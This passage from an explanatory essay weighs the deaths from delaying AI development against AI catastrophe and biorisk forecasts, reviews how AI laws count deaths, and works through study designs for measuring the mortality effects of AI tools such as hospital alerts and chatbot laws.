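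Estimates of deaths from delay can also leave out the harm that a delay prevents. In 1978 the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved, could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States. Practolol is a beta-blocker, and beta-blockers do prevent deaths after heart attacks. The FDA was slow to approve them for that use. But practolol's maker had already withdrawn it from general use in Britain because it had severely damaged some patients' eyes.

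Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals had saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that turned out to be unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This is good evidence that delaying a treatment that has already been through trials can cause deaths.

Economists could make such estimates because countries approve drugs separately and trials measure what each drug does. A similar estimate is possible for a city's ban on robotaxis, since the cars' crash rate is known. But the medicines that a future AI might invent have no trial results, and no country uses them yet.

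### 170,000 deaths a day

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplies the numbers that Andreessen left out. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

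In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it produces treatments that hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, a launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

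This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, and the threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If the treatments gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. With 41 years, it would be 2.4%.

Bostrom then lets safety improve with time, gives less weight to the distant future, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of these versions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they had the real system to study. He adds that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

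The analysis considers only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and should accept much less risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the calculation as an argument for speed, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that considering only people alive now may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not justify using the 97% to argue against a law.

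For a delay rather than a choice between now and never, the calculation is:

deaths from delay = deaths per day × days of delay × share of deaths that AI would prevent

The first factor is well known, and a law can set a value for something close to the second. The third could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants AI progress to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would slow it, but rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

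One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under Amodei's wording, biologists and hospitals could use the new model immediately, so any deaths from delay would come from delays to subsequent models.

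Two calculations estimate how much a waiting period would delay advances in AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delay is fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both calculations use models from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement isn't independent support, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain.

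With 170,000 deaths a day, those delays would cost:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 14-day wait (37 days' delay) | 60-day wait (126 days' delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 million | 21.4 million |
| 10% | 629,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 62,900 | 214,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,290 | 21,400 |

Quadrupling the wait roughly triples the deaths, while the choice of share changes them a thousandfold. The top row would require something close to Bostrom's cure for ageing. The 1% row is about what the Taiwanese heart alert would achieve in the imaginary country, after allowing for healthier patients and partial adoption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that, if AI progresses rapidly, certain diseases will cause over a million fewer deaths and life expectancy will rise by ten years. About a million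 people die worldwide every six days.

The share of deaths that AI prevents also changes over time. A delay postpones all future benefits by the same amount, so the number of lives lost up to any date depends on the share AI would have been preventing just before that date. Suppose the share rises steadily from zero to 10% over ten years. A delay of 126 days then results in about 390,000 additional deaths in the first two years and 2.1 million over the full ten years. If Amodei is right about cures, an estimate of those deaths based on what AI does for patients today will be far too low.

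These estimates assume that the pace of AI development limits the pace of medical progress. Bostrom himself doubts that near-superintelligent systems would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A four-month delay in releasing an AI model may not delay a drug that would have had to wait for a free trial site anyway.

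The 21.4 million deaths in the top row are about 0.26% of the world's population, so the wait would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.26 percentage points. At a share of 1%, the wait would need to lower that chance by only about one in 38,000. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China, so he would call four months helpful but much too short.

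### Expected deaths from an epidemic

To put numbers on the danger of going too fast, researchers mostly ask experts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. These are the median expert's answers, with the expected deaths if such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000:

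| Scenario | Risk in the year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The virology scenario adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. This figure is a minimum because an epidemic that passes the threshold could kill many more than 100,000 people. The estimate for safeguards applies to the influenza scenario, in which they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the safeguards are laws that make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders, and protections against users who try to trick a model into dangerous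 answers. Companies would also have to keep their leading models closed, so that users couldn't download them and remove those protections.

The expected number of deaths is an average over possible futures. At a risk of 1.5% a year, such an epidemic happens in 15 years out of 1,000 and kills at least 100,000 people each time, while nobody dies in one in the other 985 years.

The severity of the epidemic matters as much as its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is why the expected toll is ten times as high as in the virology scenario even though the rise in probability is smaller.

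Larger catastrophes, including those in which people lose control of AI, account for most of the expected deaths. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported a survey about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Ten per cent of today's population is about 820 million people, so the difference of eight percentage points amounts to at least 66 million expected deaths. To offset the 21.4 million in the top row of the delay table, a four-month waiting period would have to remove about a third of that difference, which would be a large effect for such a short delay. At a share of 10%, it would have to remove only about 3%.

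### How far to trust the forecasts

These probabilities are a different kind of evidence from a hospital trial's hazard ratio, which came from patients and could be overturned by a second trial. By the rule of three, it would take 200 years without a large human-caused epidemic to rule out, with 95% confidence, a 1.5% annual risk of one.

Forecasters also have little history to draw on. Cyberattack specialists have decades of incident reports, but there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated, modern biological attacks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Researchers can collect estimates more carefully, for example by having experts estimate separately, compare their reasons and then revise. The resulting intervals still reflect only each expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).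 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

The difference between two conditional forecasts isn't necessarily an effect of the condition, either. When researchers ask people to suppose that AI has passed a hard virology test by early 2026, those people may also infer that AI is advancing quickly and that governments are falling behind. The difference in their forecasts may then reflect those inferences as well as the test result, much as the apparent effect of aid can reflect income or a rival donor's money.

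OpenAI's o3 model met this condition by April 2025, when it matched the top virologists. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. If people believed the conditional forecast, later estimates for 2028 should have been near 1.5%. But a later panel of 77 forecasters and experts gave a median of 0.3%, without the fivefold rise, for a slightly broader event that included $1 trillion in damage. The panel was made up mostly or entirely of different people, and some may not have known about o3.

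That panel also predicted the result of an experiment, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

| Share who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
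|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did better here than the virologists. After seeing the results, the people who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is at least 100 fewer expected deaths a year if the outbreak is one that kills 100,000 people. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the much stronger models available now. The panel put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

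Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their beliefs about human extinction, so accuracy on those questions does not show whose long-term risk estimate to trust. The forecasters' record suggests that people expect AI's abilities to arrive later than they do, and then overestimate how much those abilities help an amateur in a laboratory. These two errors have opposite effects on estimates of expected deaths.

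### Evaluating a law afterwards

Researchers can compare Waymo's safety record with that of human drivers on the same streets, but a law on advanced AI has no such comparison group, because companies sell the same models almost everywhere. If California's rules make a model safer, people in Texas and Kenya benefit too, so comparing deaths in California with deaths elsewhere would show no effect.

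Companies also act before a law exists. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems. A researcher who compared the months before and after a later law would miss these changes or attribute them to the wrong cause. If the leading companies were all already waiting 14 days voluntarily, a law requiring 60 days would add 89 days of delay rather than 126, by Gould and Bostock's figures, and both its harms and its benefits would be smaller. The change that attracts the most attention may not have the largest effect. Lifland calculates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

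California, New York and the European Union also regulate the same few developers. If each law alone would have been enough to make them take a precaution, an estimate that removes one law at a time would show no effect for any of the laws, as with the clinic's two donors.

Most of these laws also aim to prevent disasters that may never happen. Ten years without a disaster wouldn't show that a law had worked, since its opponents would have predicted the same outcome without it. To estimate the lives saved, a researcher would have to model the disaster and how companies and governments would have reacted to early warnings. Estimates of the effects of COVID-19 lockdowns were too high when they left out that kind of reaction.

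Some restrictions let researchers compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. In June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, while others kept theirs. Researchers could use such an episode to study the value of access to a model, but not the effects of delaying every model.

### How laws count deaths

Legislators have avoided counterfactual totals and written thresholds for single incidents.

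| Law | Deaths needed | Causal wording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | "materially contribute to" | in force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53, reports of lost control | one death or injury | "causing" | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | "materially contribute to" | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
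| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | one death or serious harm to health | "directly or indirectly leads to" | in force for the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025 |

More than $1 billion of property damage also meets the "catastrophic risk" threshold in the two American laws. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York's original bill required 100 deaths or serious injuries that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled", but amendments later brought the bill close to California's law.

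A model can "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened without it, so the deaths counted towards the legal threshold could far exceed the deaths the model added. California's law partly guards against this by excluding risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The European wording is broader because it includes deaths that a system leads to indirectly, such as when a hospital tool misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses a fatal treatment.

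A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fall far below the American threshold for catastrophic risk. The threshold applies to deaths per incident, so similar cases would not be added together. In Europe, the suicide could count as a serious incident if investigators accepted the causal link. The hundreds of deaths a year that researchers attribute to data centres' electricity fit neither definition well, because they involve no single incident or identifiable victims. Deaths from a delayed cure fall outside all three laws.

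## What a credible estimate for AI would require

Legislators could write a threshold of 50 deaths or injuries into law because investigators can count the victims of a single incident. Researchers have to estimate the deaths that a hospital alert prevented, or that a chatbot caused among a million users, because nobody can count them. Estimates for aid, vaccines and AI have gone wrong in ways that better studies could avoid.

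| Requirement | A case that shows the need |
|---|---|
| A named alternative: no AI, an older model or a human service | Part of the benefit of an AI sepsis alert may come from having any alert |
| Measured exposure | The *Lancet* forecast treated the end of 83% of USAID's programmes as an 83% cut in funding |
| An effect size from a design that deals with confounding | The *Lancet* regression probably credited USAID with some of other donors' work |
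| Death data that don't depend on the exposure | Modelled HIV deaths fall when more people are on treatment, even if the pills sit in a warehouse |
| An interval that covers every uncertain step | The range for data-centre deaths in 2028 reflects two values of β and nothing else |
| Open data and code | A blogger who wanted to check the *Lancet* regression had to assemble the data himself |
| A forecast registered in advance and scored later | Nobody can fairly score the *Lancet* forecast for 2025, because the real cut was about half as deep |

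A credible estimate must state what the AI is being compared with, which is probably the requirement people neglect most. Suppose that among 10,000 people in crisis, ten would die if they had nobody to talk to, eight if they had a chatbot and five if they had a trained counsellor. The chatbot averts two deaths compared with having nobody to talk to, but causes three if it replaces the counsellor. For a new version of a chatbot, the useful comparison is usually with the old version, since few governments are choosing between ChatGPT and no ChatGPT.

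A policy can also damage the data that researchers need to judge it. The World Food Programme's count of people short of food fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025. The Center for Global Development's *Congress*, an appeal to restore data systems damaged by aid cuts, reports that the agency attributed the drop mainly to having data from fewer countries. Similarly, a sepsis alert can distort a hospital's data by changing who gets diagnosed with sepsis.

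Researchers can make a forecast easy to score by publishing predicted deaths for several levels of exposure. If the *Lancet* forecast had included cuts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, readers could now look up the prediction for the cut that happened. This is even more necessary when forecasting the effects of AI, because researchers can't know how many people will use a tool next year.

### Designs that could supply the effect size

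A hospital group can rarely install a new tool everywhere at once, so it can randomize the order with little extra effort. Wards still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison. The comparison assumes that a tool on one ward doesn't affect patients on other wards, which is false if doctors carry new habits between wards. Researchers can check for this by comparing two groups of waiting wards, those that share doctors with the early wards and those that don't.

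Bans and outages take AI away from people who did not choose to lose it. In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned at the end of the month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the public activity of programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, and then recovered. Italians also searched more for software that hides a user's location, so some were getting round the ban.

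A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with one that covered more than 36,000 users and measured output differently. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones were about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two days. The earlier result was fragile because it was the only statistically significant one of 16 main comparisons. If 16 independent comparisons all had a true effect of zero, at least one would still look significant 56% of the time.

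A ban works as an experiment only if it removes the technology and the people affected would otherwise have changed in the same way as the comparison group. Italians could still use Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, so both papers measure the loss of one chatbot for a few days. (Aid researchers have the same difficulty, since the comparison countries that Weiss and colleagues used for USAID probably received money from other donors.) *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italy with France and Portugal, warns that differences between the countries' users could bias the result.

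A month-long ban on ChatGPT would be nearly useless for studying deaths. Suppose that Italy had 330 suicides in a normal month, that 5% of those people used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT raised its users' risk by a fifth. The ban would have prevented about three deaths, but the monthly total varies by about 18 through chance alone. In a longer ban, suicides among people over 80 could be a negative control, because few people that age use chatbots. If suicides in that group changed too, the ban was probably not the reason.

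When there has been no randomised trial, researchers can write down the trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing records, which is called *emulating a target trial*. They decide who could have joined, what each group would have received and when follow-up begins. Choosing the right starting date prevents a large error. Suppose that 100,000 distressed people open accounts with a therapy chatbot that has no effect, and ten of them die each month. Half of them stop using it within six months. A study then compares deaths over the year among people who used it for at least six months with deaths among everyone else. Nobody who died in the first six months can be in the long-term group, so all 60 of those deaths are counted in the other group. In the second six months, about 30 people die in each group. The long-term group therefore has about 30 deaths and the other group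 about 90, so the chatbot appears to cut deaths by two-thirds.

An emulated trial avoids this by grouping people by what they received on the first day, such as one version of the chatbot or another. It still assumes that the records contain every important reason why people ended up in one group rather than another. Someone who opens a chatbot at three in the morning, for example, may be in more danger than any record shows. Deaths from cancer, which the chatbot is unlikely to affect, could be a negative control.

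When some states pass a law before others, researchers can use difference-in-differences, but they have to assume that deaths in all the states would have followed parallel paths without the law. Legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and deaths usually return to a more normal level afterward with or without a law. Researchers can check for this by plotting deaths over several earlier years and by repeating the analysis as if the law had begun two years before it did. An apparent effect at that false date would suggest that the assumption may be wrong.

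### A hospital alert introduced ward by ward

Suppose that a hospital group wants to know whether an AI alert prevents deaths. It has 40 wards, each admitting 150 patients a month, and 2% of patients die. (All the inputs in this example are assumptions.) A 15% reduction, about what the Saudi sepsis trial found, would lower the risk from p₁ = 2% to p₂ = 1.7%. If a computer assigned each patient by chance, the number needed in each group would be:

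n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A study would need about 31,700 patients in each group, or 63,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

Nurses can't easily respond to alerts for one patient and do without them for the next, so the hospital will have to randomise wards rather than patients. Giving the alert to 20 wards and comparing them with the other 20 would probably fail, however long the study ran, because patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar illnesses. If the ward explains 0.1% of the variation in who dies, 20 wards can provide no more information than 20,000 independent patients (20 ÷ 0.001), but the study needs 31,700.

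Introducing the alert in stages solves this, because each ward is also compared with itself. All 40 wards start without the alert, and four wards chosen at random start using it every three months. The study takes 33 months, and the regression has fixed effects for each ward and each three-month period. But this design needs about three times as many patients as a study that randomises individuals.

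| Reduction in deaths | Patients needed if randomised individually | Patients needed ward by ward | Time with these 40 wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14,600 | 44,500 | 7 months |
| 15% | 63,300 | 193,500 | 2 years 8 months |
| 5% | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 25 years |

The study needs fewer patients if they are sicker. On wards where 6% of patients die, detecting a 15% reduction in deaths takes about 62,000 patients, roughly the size of the Saudi trial. But if the wards already have a simple alert that prevents 15% of deaths, and the hospital group wants to know whether an AI alert prevents another 5%, it needs about 2.2 million patients. Few hospitals will therefore learn from deaths alone whether an AI alert is slightly better than a simple one.

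Running the alert silently on the waiting wards, to record which patients it would have flagged, would allow a comparison of flagged patients alone. Suppose the alert flags a tenth of patients, who account for half of all deaths and get all the benefit. That comparison would then reduce the admissions needed from 193,500 to about 83,000. The unflagged patients would serve as a negative control. But an ethics committee would want rules for stopping early, because the system would be recording danger signs that no doctor sees.

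The supplier will probably update its software several times in 33 months. The hospital would do better to accept the updates and estimate the effect of subscribing to the alert, since that is what other hospitals would be buying. If it insisted on one version throughout, it could end up with a good estimate for an obsolete product.

### A chatbot law in ten states

Suppose that ten American states require chatbots to connect users who express suicidal intent to a human counsellor. To keep the arithmetic simple, every state has the same population and 980 suicides a year, or 49,000 nationwide. Researchers compare the number of suicides in the two years before the law with the number in the two years after it, both in these ten states and in the other forty.

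Chance is one source of error. States also drift apart for their own reasons, such as unemployment or drug use. Assume that a typical state's suicide rate moves by 4% relative to the national trend between the two periods. The standard error of the estimated effect is then:

√(2/19,600 + 2/78,400 + 0.04² × (1/10 + 1/40)) = 1.8%

The first two terms account for chance, and the last accounts for drift. The figures 19,600 and 78,400 are the numbers of suicides in each group of states over two years. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the law must change the rate by 2.8 times the standard error.

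| States with the law | Smallest change likely to be detected | Deaths a year in those states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 142 |
| 10 | 5.1% | 497 |
| 25 | 4.1% | 993 |

A realistic law would probably do less than this. If a tenth of the people who die by suicide had told a chatbot about it, and the law saved one in five of them, suicides would fall by 2%, or 196 a year in the ten states. The study would have only about a 20% chance of a statistically significant result. An estimated benefit would have to be at least 3.5% to be significant, so a significant estimate would exaggerate the true effect by three-quarters or more. The study could still test claims of larger benefits. If it found no change, a benefit above 3.5%, or about 350 lives a year, would be unlikely.

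The law's effect would still be hard to detect in a study of young people alone. Suppose they account for 1,200 suicides a year in the ten states, and a third of those who died had told a chatbot. The same law would reduce their suicides by 6.7%, but the smallest change likely to be detected would rise to 9.9% because there are fewer deaths. Using a more common outcome, such as emergency visits for self-harm, would remove most of the chance error. But if those visits drifted as much as suicides, the smallest change likely to be detected would still be about 4%.

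The comparison would also fail if chatbot companies made the same change in all 50 states, as it would for California's AI law. A synthetic control would have the same flaw. The researchers would need OpenAI to tell them which version ran where and when. With that much cooperation, they would learn more by linking conversations to death records.

### Reporting standards and access to data

WHO's *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER), published in 2016, list 18 items that researchers should report when they estimate health in several populations from several sources of data. These include which uncertainties they left out and how others can get their code. GATHER doesn't cover results from a single study, so it would suit a worldwide estimate of chatbot deaths but not the trial on 40 wards. A newer checklist, TARGET, has 21 items for studies that emulate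 a randomised trial. A study that follows either checklist can still be wrong, but readers should find its mistakes sooner.

Incident reports are a source of counted deaths. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a company that suspects its high-risk AI system has caused a death to report it within ten days of learning about the incident. Hospital AI is mostly exempt from this rule. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that makers of medical devices report under the Act only when their AI infringes fundamental rights, because other rules already require them to report deaths.

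The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as in force since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

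The European Commission wants its reports to be compatible with the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Combining the two would produce a longer list of deaths, but calculating a death rate would also require the number of users.

The companies know how many users they have. Waymo publishes its mileage, but most chatbot companies publish little more than totals and percentages. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put this at about 490,000 people in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. They found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but they also found no systematic studies of the question, and they note that outside researchers have little access to real conversations. The lack of evidence is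 therefore a poor reason to think chatbots harmless. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI safety measures in general, which are hard to evaluate because so few incidents are reported.

Researchers' access to data may soon improve in Europe. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, more than three times the threshold. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to let approved researchers use some of its data to study risks to society, according to Search Engine Journal. However, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so researchers may get data on searches but not on private conversations about suicide.

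### From illustration to causal estimate

An estimate doesn't have to meet every requirement to be useful, but its quality should limit what people use it for.

| Grade | Basis | Example | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative calculation | Mostly assumed inputs | Deaths from a 60-day wait between AI models | Whether to commission a study; cheap precautions that are easy to reverse |
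| Modelled projection | An effect measured elsewhere, applied to new people or places | Deaths from data-centre pollution | Choices between options that share the same errors, such as two sites for a data centre |
| Observational comparison | Measured exposure and recorded outcomes, but no random assignment | Waymo's injury crashes | Gradual expansion with monitoring; full adoption if the effect is too large for bias to explain |
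| Causal estimate | Random assignment or something close to it, with recorded deaths | The Taiwanese trial of heart alerts | Adopting or withdrawing a tool for similar patients, preferably after a second trial |

An estimate's grade can fall when somebody applies it to a different setting. The Taiwanese trial gives a causal estimate for its own patients, but the figure of 1,133 deaths averted by the alert in the imaginary country is a modelled projection. A projection can also be reliable for one purpose and not another. If β is twice as high as it should be, the estimated deaths from data centres in Oregon and Iowa are also about twice as high as they should be, but Iowa is still the worse place to build.

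Waiting for a better estimate can sometimes do more harm than acting on a bad one. The Center for Global Development has called the absence of evidence on humanitarian aid "an excuse for inaction". The World Food Programme estimated that cuts to its funding in 2025 could leave 3 million people in a hunger emergency without aid and push another 13.7 million from crisis into emergency. The Center for Global Development assumed that daily deaths would rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 in the first group and from 0.5 to 1 in the second, which adds up to about 985 extra deaths a day. These death rates are little more than guesses, but even if the total is ten times too high, nearly 100 more people would die each day that a government waited for a survey.

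Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting can leave people unprotected. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm the bad outcome would do. Suppose a hospital tool has a 60% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths a year across a country and a 40% chance of causing 200. Adopting it everywhere at once would save 520 lives a year on average. Introducing it in random order over three years would save 780 fewer lives during that period, because on average only half the hospitals would have it. Afterwards, the country would save an extra 80 lives a year on average, because hospitals would drop the tool if it proved harmful. It would take nearly ten years for those extra lives to make up for the 780, and by then the tool would probably be obsolete.

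If the bad outcome were 1,000 deaths a year instead of 200, the random introduction would first fail to save 300 lives and then save an extra 400 a year, making up for the loss in nine months. If the hospitals would need three years to install the tool anyway, drawing lots for the order would cause no extra deaths.
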